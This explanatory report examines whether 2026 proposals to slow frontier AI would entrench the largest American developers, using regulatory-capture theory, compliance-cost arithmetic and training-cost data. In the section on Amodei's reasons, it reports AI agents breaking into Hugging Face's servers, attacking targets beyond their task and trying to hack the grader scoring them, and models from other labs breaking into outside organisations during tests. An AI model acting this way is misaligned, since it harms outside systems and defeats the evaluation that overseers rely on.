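# Would slowdown rules for frontier AI entrench the largest American AI firms?

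## What regulatory capture means and how a safety rule can favour large firms

Frontier models are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far, and only a few companies build them. Some legislators, researchers and developers want slowdown rules, which are laws or agreements among firms that limit how fast these models' capabilities rise or that delay their training or release. Supporters say safety work needs the time to keep up. Critics reply that audits, approval procedures and agreements between leading laboratories would leave only a few American corporations able to build the most capable systems. European companies and officials, including the French developer Mistral, pressed this objection after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September 2026.

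### Capture and entrenchment

The objection usually mixes two claims that call for different remedies. The first is that incumbents, the firms already established among the leaders of their market, shaped the rule to suit themselves. Scholars call this regulatory capture, the process by which a regulated industry bends rules or regulators to its own interest and away from the public's. The second is that the rule causes entrenchment, meaning that incumbents become harder to catch or replace, whether or not anyone intended that. If incumbents wrote a bad rule, somebody else should rewrite it, but an exemption or a subsidy may be enough when a well-meant rule happens to harm small firms.

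A safety rule can entrench large firms even if they have not captured the regulator. *Protection without Capture* (Daniel Carpenter, 2004) models an agency that must approve products before sale, with drug regulation as the main application. The agency learns more about a product the longer it waits, and must decide when it knows enough to stop waiting, under political pressure that varies by product. Consumers in the model organise to differing degrees and producers do not organise at all, but large, old firms still have an advantage. A firm that submits many applications can expect faster and more likely approval, in some cases even if its reputation for safety is below the industry average. The first firms to enter a market niche can expect shorter waits than later entrants, even those that offer known improvements.

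Capture need not entrench anybody, because an industry can also use its influence to weaken a rule or stop one from passing, which saves every regulated firm money, including small ones. Carpenter and David Moss (2014) call this corrosive capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. One of their examples is the federal bank regulators who ruled, in the 1990s and early 2000s, that state mortgage laws did not apply to national banks and federal thrifts. In the book's conclusion, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, they judge that industry pressure to shrink regulation is now probably considerably more common than pressure to expand it. This may be partly because firms find it easier to coordinate on lowering costs, which helps most of them, than on raising a barrier to entry, which helps some and hurts others. The absence of a slowdown rule could therefore also be the result of capture, and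 a critic who finds incumbents lobbying still has to check whether they are trying to strengthen regulation or weaken it.

### Why a firm would want regulation

The modern theory of regulatory capture starts with George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in their chapter on it, but the two are now closely associated. Stigler asked why an industry with political power would not simply seek money from the government. His answer was that a cash subsidy attracts new firms, which take a share of it, while control over entry keeps them out. American oil import quotas cost consumers $5 billion a year or more, and Stigler argued that refiners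 preferred them to cash because they would have had to split the cash with every new refiner. He proposed the general hypothesis that every industry with enough political power will seek to control entry. His evidence included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not allowed a single new trunk airline to start since its creation in 1938.

Stigler also observed in the same article that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, because legislators listen to them. When the government allocated the oil quotas, the smallest refiners received 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest received 3.8 percent. This complicates applying the article to AI, because a legislature that exempted small developers from a safety law would be following the same pattern.

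Sam Peltzman, another economist in this tradition, later held a softer version of the idea. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts his point that regulation can do good on balance and still reduce competition. Established companies can afford the high cost of proving new drugs safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer, drove many smaller banks out of the market.

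Stigler explains why an industry might want protection from outsiders, but he is less help in explaining why a firm would support a rule that will cost it money. Steven Salop and David Scheffman, writing for the US Federal Trade Commission's Bureau of Economics, offered an explanation in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). They argued that a firm that prices below cost to drive out competitors loses money now in the hope of profits later, while a firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit at once. This can work even if no rival leaves the market, because rivals with higher costs produce less and the price goes up. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may shut rivals out while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

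Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. The dominant firm sets the price, and each small firm produces until its marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, equals that price. Now something raises costs for everybody. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does, which in their model happens when

ΔAC < ΔMC ÷ (1 + ε ÷ [(1 − σ) × εₛ])

Here ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, ΔMC the rise in the fringe's marginal cost, σ the dominant firm's market share, ε the elasticity of demand (how sharply buyers cut back when the price rises) and εₛ the elasticity of the fringe's supply. In an invented example where the dominant firm holds half the market and the two elasticities are equal, the divisor is 3. A rule that adds $3 to the fringe's cost per unit then raises the price by $1, and the dominant firm gains if the rule adds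 less than $1 to its own cost per unit. The formula also implies that the strategy fails if buyers would leave at the slightest price rise, because the price then cannot go up. That could happen in AI if customers have a cheap substitute that the rule doesn't cover, such as an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its trained parameters so that others can run and modify it.

Much of the cost of complying with a safety law, however, does not rise with each unit sold. An audit of a model costs about the same whether the model has a thousand customers or a hundred million. *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, by Morten Hviid and Matthew Olczak, names increased regulation as one way a firm's rivals can come to face higher fixed costs. It shows that, in a wide range of economic models of markets with few sellers, a well-placed firm can profit from raising every firm's fixed costs, even when its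 own rise as much as its rivals' or more, because some rivals drop out. This establishes a possible motive, but not that any AI company has acted on it.

A rule can also draw support from people with different motives. When the economist Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed federal rules, he expected industry to oppose the costly ones, but he met industry representatives who feared he might get rid of them. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this with the laws that close American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws on moral grounds, which gives the laws a public justification. Bootleggers support them because they profit from selling illegally while legal sellers are closed. Regulators like the laws too, because they are easy to administer. Yandle thought regulators generally prefer uniform rules, which leave an agency fewer chances to make mistakes and cost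 less to enforce. Uniform rules are also the kind that burden small firms most.

The story of the bootleggers and Baptists doesn't discredit the Baptists, though people who apply it to AI often read it that way. It has no bearing on whether drinking on Sundays does harm. The head of an AI laboratory may also be both Baptist and bootlegger, sincerely worried about the technology and well placed to profit from the remedy.

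### What would count as proof

Some firm nearly always gains from a rule, so a firm's gain doesn't show that the rule was meant to benefit it. But Stigler wrote in a later note, which Carpenter and Moss quote, that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects." Carpenter and Moss think this advice did lasting damage to the field. In 1987, for example, the economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that American workplace-safety and environmental rules fell more heavily on small firms and on Southern industries, and concluded that large firms were using regulation as a weapon. Bartel and Thomas inferred capture from a finding about entrenchment. The economist Roger Noll objected to this kind of argument because every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

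Carpenter and Moss set three requirements for a claim of regulatory capture. The claimant must give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn, show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's, and show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. A motive is not enough, and neither is a benefit to the industry, which may come from coincidence, error or bureaucratic drift, or be a by-product of a rule that serves the public well.

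Two historical cases in their book show how claims of capture can fail the test. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, arguing that the commission it had created would come to see things the railroads' way. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it shows only that a man with a stake in the matter predicted it. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast spectrum. Later writers attributed the refusal to established broadcasters who wanted no competition, but Moss and Carpenter report that the evidence for this is "essentially zero", and that every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, supported the decision.

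New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, an essay on the book, calls the definition exceptionally demanding. It points out that the book admits this in a footnote, which says that even the Civil Aeronautics Board, the closest case, does not clearly meet the definition. The book also accepts that its test may miss some real capture. Other scholars use much broader definitions. Ernesto Dal Bó's, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adopts in its discussion of technology companies, covers any process through which special interests affect state intervention. By that standard almost every law on AI is captured by some interest, so the charge is easy to prove but not very informative. The stricter definition is more useful here, as long as a failure to prove capture is not treated as evidence that none occurred.

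Proof that industry has captured a rule is not enough to justify scrapping it. Moss and Carpenter start with a regulation's benefits (B), then subtract its costs (K) and the further loss from capture (C). If B − K − C is still large enough to justify having the rule, they call the capture weak. The industry's influence harms the public, but the public would still be worse off without the rule. Capture is strong only when C wipes out the gain, and only strong capture justifies abolishing the rule or starting afresh. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is quite rare.

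### What researchers have found in AI policy

The best-known study of capture in this field comes from October 2024, two years before the present dispute. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about the influence of industry on the regulation of general-purpose AI in the United States. They counted how many of the interviews brought up each channel of influence:

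| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Academic capture | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

Cultural capture means that officials come to share the industry's way of seeing things, in this case because they respect its standing. The counts record what a small group of experts believed, so they cannot show how often any channel changed a law. The experts' fears are more informative. Wei and colleagues report that the group worried mainly about capture that leads to no regulation of AI, to weak regulation, or to regulation that stresses some goals at the expense of others. The last of these is partly compatible with the European complaint, but the first two count against it.

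A larger study from May 2026, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, leans in the same direction and argues that governments should treat the industry's influence as an emergency. It identified 27 patterns of corporate capture in news articles about large international AI events, according to University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. One of the most common is the argument that regulation stifles innovation, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. News coverage is a skewed sample because quiet influence is seldom reported, but the pattern it picks up most readily is companies arguing for fewer rules.

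Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) puts AI lobbying in Washington at a record $130 million for 2025, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each reached new highs in the first quarter of 2026. This spending is evidence that companies tried to influence policy, but it meets only part of the test for capture because it doesn't show what each company asked for.

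Industries other than AI could also capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central regulator would attract pressure from established groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, media companies, and the health care and education sectors. Stigler found a similar pattern in the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be stricter where railroads did more short-haul business, which trucks could take from them.

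### A fixed duty and a revenue threshold

A safety rule can entrench large firms without capture, mostly because a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. Compliance cost is the money, staff and delay it takes to meet a rule. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety law requires every developer of frontier models to keep a security team, commission an audit and file reports, and that this costs $10 million a year whatever the firm's size. The last column of the table adds a revenue threshold, which exempts firms with yearly revenue below $500 million.

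| Yearly revenue (invented) | $10 million duty as a share of revenue | The same duty with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $50 million | 20% | 0 |

Without the threshold, the smallest firm carries a burden a thousand times heavier, relative to its revenue, than the largest. The threshold removes that problem but gives mid-sized firms a reason to stay below it. For example, a developer with revenue of $499 million that keeps a fifth of it as profit makes just under $100 million. If one more contract takes it over the threshold, it bears the full $10 million cost of complying, and its revenue must reach $550 million before its profit recovers. Until then it makes less than it did below the threshold, so it has reason to turn customers away, delay a launch, or split itself in two if the law counts the halves separately. It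 might also sell itself to a much larger firm. That firm already pays for a security team and an audit, and if its existing arrangements can cover the new models, the business is worth up to $10 million a year more to it than on its own. Legislators can reduce the sudden jump in costs by phasing the duties in as revenue grows.

A compute threshold applies a rule to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, whatever the size of the firm. The amount is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, the elementary arithmetic steps a computer performs). A start-up with little revenue but generous investors can exceed the threshold, while a large corporation that trains only small models stays below it. Compute thresholds and firm-based thresholds therefore protect different firms, and a law can combine them. A compute threshold also gives developers near it a reason to stop a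 training run just before reaching it.

### Entry costs and delay

A yearly cost shrinks relative to revenue as a firm grows. A one-off cost of entry, such as a secure facility that a developer must build before it may train a model, falls due before there is any revenue, so investors have to cover it. Incumbents have already paid this cost and may therefore lose interest in repealing the rule. The economist W. Kip Viscusi saw this with the American limits on cotton dust in textile mills. The large firms stopped asking for changes after they had complied, presumably, he wrote, because the capital cost now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss object that broad public support or legislative inertia would also explain the firms' silence. That is a fair objection about motive, but newcomers had to raise the capital whatever the large firms' reasons were.

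Delay hurts a firm less if it already has products to sell. During a six-month review, again with invented figures, a start-up that spends $20 million a month and has nothing on the market would spend $120 million with no sales. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue would take in about $25 billion over the same period from the models it already sells. But a slowdown rule differs from most regulation because delay can also work against the leaders. A rule that holds back only the most capable models makes the leading firms wait while the firms behind them close the gap, whereas a rule that holds back everyone who tries to reach the frontier preserves the lead. Much of the disagreement over entrenchment is about which of these effects a proposal would have.

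### Compliance costs as measured

Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic (2024), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, measured what firms across the American economy actually spend on compliance. They used detailed occupational data to calculate the share of each firm's wage bill that goes to people doing compliance work. Their 2023 working paper puts the average share for 2002 to 2014 at between 1.34% and 3.33%, or $239 billion in 2014.

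The burden rises and then falls as firms grow. Trebbi and Zhang report in the published article that the share is about 47% higher at firms with around 500 employees than at the smallest firms, and The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* puts it about 18% higher than at large firms. Fixed costs help to explain the decline from mid-sized firms to large ones. The economists also point to uneven enforcement and to tiered rules that impose less on small firms, which would account for the light burdens on the smallest firms. The $500 million threshold in the invented example has roughly the same effect, leaving the middle firm with the heaviest burden. But the measured gaps are tens of percent, while the gap in the example without a threshold is a factor of a thousand. Real regulation contains many exemptions and many duties that grow with the firm, so a critic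 who assumes one flat fee for every firm will overstate the harm.

These figures are a limited guide to the effects of AI rules. They cover all regulation in all industries and stop in 2014. They omit firms that gave up before they started. They also leave out what firms pay to outside lawyers, accountants and compliance advisers. Trebbi and colleagues consider this omission small because surveys put outside advisers at 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but outside spending would be central under a law that requires an independent audit. Headcount is also a poor measure of an AI developer's size, since a developer may employ a few hundred people and spend far more on computation than on wages.

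### Four questions for any rule

Judging a rule or proposal requires answering four questions. The first is whom it binds: every developer, only those above a threshold of revenue or computation, or only the signatories of an agreement. The second is how much it costs firms of different sizes, including the cost of entry as well as yearly costs, and how long it delays them. The third is who supported it and who opposed it. This question tests for capture, and answering it requires evidence of what companies did as well as what they stood to gain. The fourth is what happened to competition once the rule took effect. Only this question tests entrenchment directly, and for a rule that has not yet taken effect, the answer can only be a forecast.

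## What frontier training costs before any rule is added

Most companies cannot afford to build a frontier model, even with no slowdown rule in force. A critic who says that a rule would leave only a few American firms at the frontier therefore has to show that it would exclude a company that could otherwise afford to compete. To do that, the critic must estimate how concentrated frontier development already is and whether it is becoming more so.

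### The final training run

The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year, according to *Trends in AI* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI inputs and capabilities. Costs grow more slowly than computation because chips become better value. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. Dividing five by 1.49 gives about 3.4, close to Epoch's figure for cost growth.

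Dollar estimates for individual models are older and rougher. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) compares several methods. One counts electricity and the wear on chips, servers and network equipment during the final training run. Epoch AI found that this cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year across 45 models that ranked in the top ten for training computation when they came out. Another method uses cloud rental prices for the same hardware and gives a similar growth rate, a factor of 2.6 a year, but costs about twice as high on average. These higher estimates are probably too high, since developers usually own their hardware or rent it at privately agreed rates. The paper projects that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continues.

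Much less is known about the closed models of 2026, whose developers don't release the trained parameters. The largest training run of known size is still the one for Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the fivefold annual trend held, the largest run a year later would have taken about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but that is an extrapolation.

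### Research, staff and data centres

A developer also pays for experiments, abandoned attempts, staff, and the computation used to answer customers' requests. The best public evidence on these costs is Anthropic's IPO prospectus, filed in October 2026. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models, while serving paying customers took $2.38 billion. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides the $5.93 billion, so readers can't tell from the prospectus what a single model cost to train.

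Staff are expensive, but at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, compute costs more than salaries, marketing and everything else combined, according to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*. The Chinese figures come from stock-market filings, but the Anthropic figures predate its prospectus and rely on press reports.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, and another $0.9 billion a year to run. A developer can rent capacity instead, but the contracts may be almost as hard to get out of as ownership. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion through 2033 and Amazon $110 billion through 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. In some of Anthropic's other deals, a company created for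 the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom backs the debt. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases totalled about $895.4 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. An entrant would need suppliers and lenders willing to trust it on similar terms.

### Who can pay

Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and spent nearly $10 billion on compute. At the end of June it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. The 2026 figures are probably unaudited, because American rules require an audit of a company's yearly accounts but not its quarterly ones.

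OpenAI's unaudited numbers are less certain because they come from what it told investors. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* relies on one unnamed person for the revenue figure. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian news report, gives an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the quarter. It also notes that Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them, which makes Anthropic look larger. According to Dir.bg's *OpenAI губи над 10 млрд. долара за тримесечие въпреки рекордните приходи*, OpenAI estimated its yearly revenue at the current pace at about $50 billion, some $20 billion less than investors had heard a month earlier.

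The other leading American laboratories belong to companies with large businesses outside AI. Epoch AI counts five laboratories at the frontier of computing capacity in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. The companies with the largest data-centre networks, including Google, were on track for nearly $700 billion of capital spending on AI in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Some of that pays for leases and power contracts for future capacity, and much of the capacity will serve other customers.

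Chinese developers have far less revenue. Epoch estimates that the six leading Chinese AI firms together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. The fund manager Evli puts the revenues of DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) only in the order of a billion dollars. China is also short of computing capacity. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

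In September 2025, Mistral announced that it had raised €1.7 billion in a round led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 was about five times that. The Mistral figure is more than a year old, but even ten times that amount would be less than a sixth of Anthropic's cash. Mistral blames European finance for part of the difficulty in raising money. Its policy paper *European AI: A playbook to own it* puts Europe's share of the world's venture capital funds at 5%, compared with 52% for the United States and around 40% for China.

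| Developer | Revenue | Spending or funds | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $16.96 billion, Q3 2026 | Nearly $10 billion on compute, Q3 2026 | Amended prospectus and Epoch's analysis; probably unaudited |
| OpenAI | $10 billion, Q3 2026 | Operating loss of $10.9 billion, Q3 2026 | Press reports of figures given to investors; unaudited |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI | In the order of $1 billion a year | No comparable figure | Company disclosures and press reports |
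| Mistral | No comparable figure | €1.7 billion raised, September 2025 | Company announcement |

### Why the market tends to concentrate

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue that the technology itself favours a small number of firms. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), they conclude that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it more cheaply than several. They expect strong competition among less capable models. Their later article *Concentrating intelligence* (2025) develops the argument from economies of scale and the inputs developers need.

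The economies of scale come from development costs, which run to billions of dollars and, like fixed compliance costs, weigh more on small firms. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use, or about 36 cents per dollar of revenue. A rival with the same programme and a tenth of the revenue would spend $3.64 per dollar of revenue.

Chips and skilled people are also scarce, which helps firms that can commit money early. Anthropic told investors that its customers have consistently wanted more computing power than it had, and that the short-term capacity it buys to fill the gap usually costs more per unit. If a company with $131.7 billion can't get all the chips it wants, a newcomer without long contracts will probably do worse. Mistral's policy paper calls talent the most critical resource in the AI race, and European companies have to compete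 for it against employers elsewhere that pay more.

A developer with many users has a further advantage, because it learns where its model fails and earns revenue to pay for the next one. By 2026, models were also helping to build their successors. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless its models learn to improve their successors. If that is right, the developer with the best model also has the best tool for building the next one, and its lead could grow without help from any regulator.

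Korinek and Vipra's concern about vertical integration, where one company controls several stages of production, applies to the cloud companies. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. They and Microsoft also rent computing power to it, sell its models to their own customers and offer competing models. Their marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. A new developer would need similar help from companies that have reason to prefer their own products.

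Anthropic's history is also evidence that entry is possible. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and by June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and used only $9.4 billion of that. Its customers had paid for much of its growth. But its spending on compute rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026, about 90 times as much. A company trying to follow the same path now would have to spend far more to compete, before it had customers to help cover the cost. It could at least look for chips elsewhere, since Epoch AI estimates that the five leading laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

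A few firms can also dominate a market because customers prefer their products. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power, and adds that much depends on how the market is defined. Anthropic and OpenAI take 89% of the revenue of 34 AI start-ups, according to an analysis reported by The Decoder. But on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many models, the American share of the text processed fell from around 70% to nearer 30% in a year, according to an opinion article in The Brussels Times. Neither figure covers the whole market, since the first leaves out Google and Meta, and OpenRouter handles only part of the world's demand.

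### The falling cost of following

Reaching any fixed level of capability gets cheaper even as frontier training gets more expensive. If hardware performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, hardware time that cost $100 million in 2023 would cost about $30 million in 2026, and better software reduces the bill further. Prices to customers differ even more. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million input tokens (the small units of text a model reads), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs $5.

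Cheaper developers have therefore stayed close behind. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI, based on an index that combines many capability tests. Its earlier estimate was three months. The lag is longer in some fields, such as cyber capabilities, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that the open models GLM 5.3, from Z.ai, and Kimi K3, from Moonshot, can already do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. In agentic tasks, a model works through many steps on its own.

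Mistral's release of Mistral Large 4 in October 2026 is evidence that a European company can also still train large models, but only independent tests can establish how far behind the leaders it is.

A lag of four months doesn't mean that a follower could take the lead four months from now. The lag is usually measured by how long ago a closed model first reached the open model's score, and the best closed models may have moved well past that score since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026, using a different index. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, which matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already scored 60. In Epoch's data, the average gap since January was 8 points, and the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year. At that pace a follower needs about seven months to reach the leaders' present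 level, and the leaders will have advanced further by then.

Following is also easier than leading. A follower knows that the result is possible, can learn from published methods, and may train its model on a leading model's answers, a practice called distillation. The leader has to pay for untried experiments, including the ones that fail. Z.ai matched a model from a few months ago on a tiny fraction of Anthropic's revenue, which is impressive but doesn't establish that Z.ai could have built that model first.

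### What a rule could add

Most companies have no chance of reaching the frontier, with or without a slowdown rule. The rule's effect on entry therefore has to be measured among the few that might get there, such as the weaker of the five American laboratories, the best-funded Chinese developers, perhaps Mistral with much more capital, and large corporations that have not yet tried. The $10 million yearly duty in the earlier invented example would equal about 0.025% of Anthropic's current spending on compute, and 1% for a challenger that spent $1 billion a year on compute. Unless real compliance costs are far higher, paperwork and audits are unlikely to decide who competes at the frontier. A long delay, a licence that regulators rarely grant, or an agreement that cuts outsiders off from chips could matter much more.

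The followers, by contrast, have already met the cost of building models somewhat behind the frontier, and they put pressure on the leaders' prices. A leading firm that wanted to use regulation against its rivals would therefore have good reason to target them. This makes evidence of capture more likely to appear in rules that reach open-weight models or distillation than in rules that apply only to the most capable systems. But a rule meant for the most capable systems can also come to cover followers. If legislators set its compute threshold at a certain number of FLOP and never raise it, cheaper chips will bring more followers under the rule each year.

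High costs still do not make the critics' worry trivial. With only five laboratories at the frontier, a rule that stopped a sixth from joining would harm competition more than one that removed a single firm from a field of sixty. But a slowdown rule could also make entry easier if it limited how much computation the leaders may use. At the present growth rate, training costs rise about twelvefold in two years. A challenger that can't keep up with that increase might be able to afford frontier training if costs stopped rising. A rule that delayed only the release of models would not help challengers in this way, because the leaders could keep spending while they waited.

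## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier development

Slowing frontier AI became a mainstream proposal in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, one of the leading laboratories, asked for it in an essay. He called his plan "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing the growth of capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. The phrase was already the title of a July 2026 open letter, which his essay links to. On 30 November he published a second essay that turned the plan into principles for American legislation.

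### Why Amodei asked for a slowdown

One of Amodei's two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speedup to AI doing AI research, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the estimate.

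The other reason is an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the company's servers with stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Amodei stresses that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader that was scoring them. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That is one executive's forecast, but Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into outside organisations during tests.

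Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach safety researchers much. He argues that today's models give them plenty to study. He believes slowing development could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if it gave developers an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities and they used the time well.

### From three steps to five principles

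The September plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they can verify its promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Amodei wrote that parts of this step are legally difficult and need government support, which is why the plan includes a request for an antitrust exemption. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

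The agreement among companies matters most for competition, because the firms already at the frontier would decide how fast to move. Amodei says coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI." His statement implies that the leading firms would keep their places. A critic can read it as a promise to protect them. The more charitable reading is that a company that slows down alone loses ground, so none will do it for long unless its rivals do too.

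*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) relies more on law and less on agreement. It still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes five principles instead. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the plan, lists them in some detail. The last column below is an inference from what each principle demands.

| Principle | What a developer would have to do | What it would cost |
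|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents | Mostly staff, and about the same however many customers the model has |
| Testing and auditing | Submit to tests by a government agency or a licensed outside body; the government could block training, internal use or release | Testing costs and delay |
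| Embedded evaluators | Give outside assessors employee-like access | Staff time and some exposure of trade secrets |
| Speed limit | Wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones | Slower research, while sales can continue |
| Pacing | Meet set safety and security requirements before training or deploying models above set capability levels | Security and safeguards, which the developer must pay for before the new model earns anything |

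An agency would set the capability levels for the fifth principle, and Amodei suggests giving this job to the AI safety body at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. He prefers this kind of blocking to a cap on computation. A cap could have helped challengers by stopping the cost of frontier training from rising. Blocking lets the leaders spend as much as they like if their safeguards are good enough.

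Anthropic's own preparations suggest what good enough might require. It moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others are following, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Anthropic is large enough to do this easily, but a developer with a few hundred employees couldn't move a hundred of them to safety work without giving up much of its research. The burden would be heavier than the $10 million audit-and-reporting duty in the earlier hypothetical, although a challenger with a simpler system to protect might need fewer people.

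### Whom the principles would bind

All five principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. They would therefore cover a small company with a frontier model but not a large one that only used other companies' models. Amodei denies that he wants to hamper smaller firms. Hot Air quotes him as writing that the regulation Anthropic has supported "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". A law that applies "disproportionately" to those companies could still place some duties on firms further back.

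How far back the rules reach depends on how legislators define a frontier model. An earlier draft bill, which Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and Politico published in October, set a low threshold. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, objected that it counted any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as a frontier system, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Grok 4, from July 2025, took an estimated fifty times that much computation, and Hot Air puts current frontier models at a hundred times the threshold.

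Sacks thought some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". "Most" is a guess, but he is right that the rules would cover more companies over time, because more firms cross a fixed threshold as chips get cheaper. Sacks and Hot Air both oppose Anthropic's plans, but the figure is specific and anyone can check it against the published draft.

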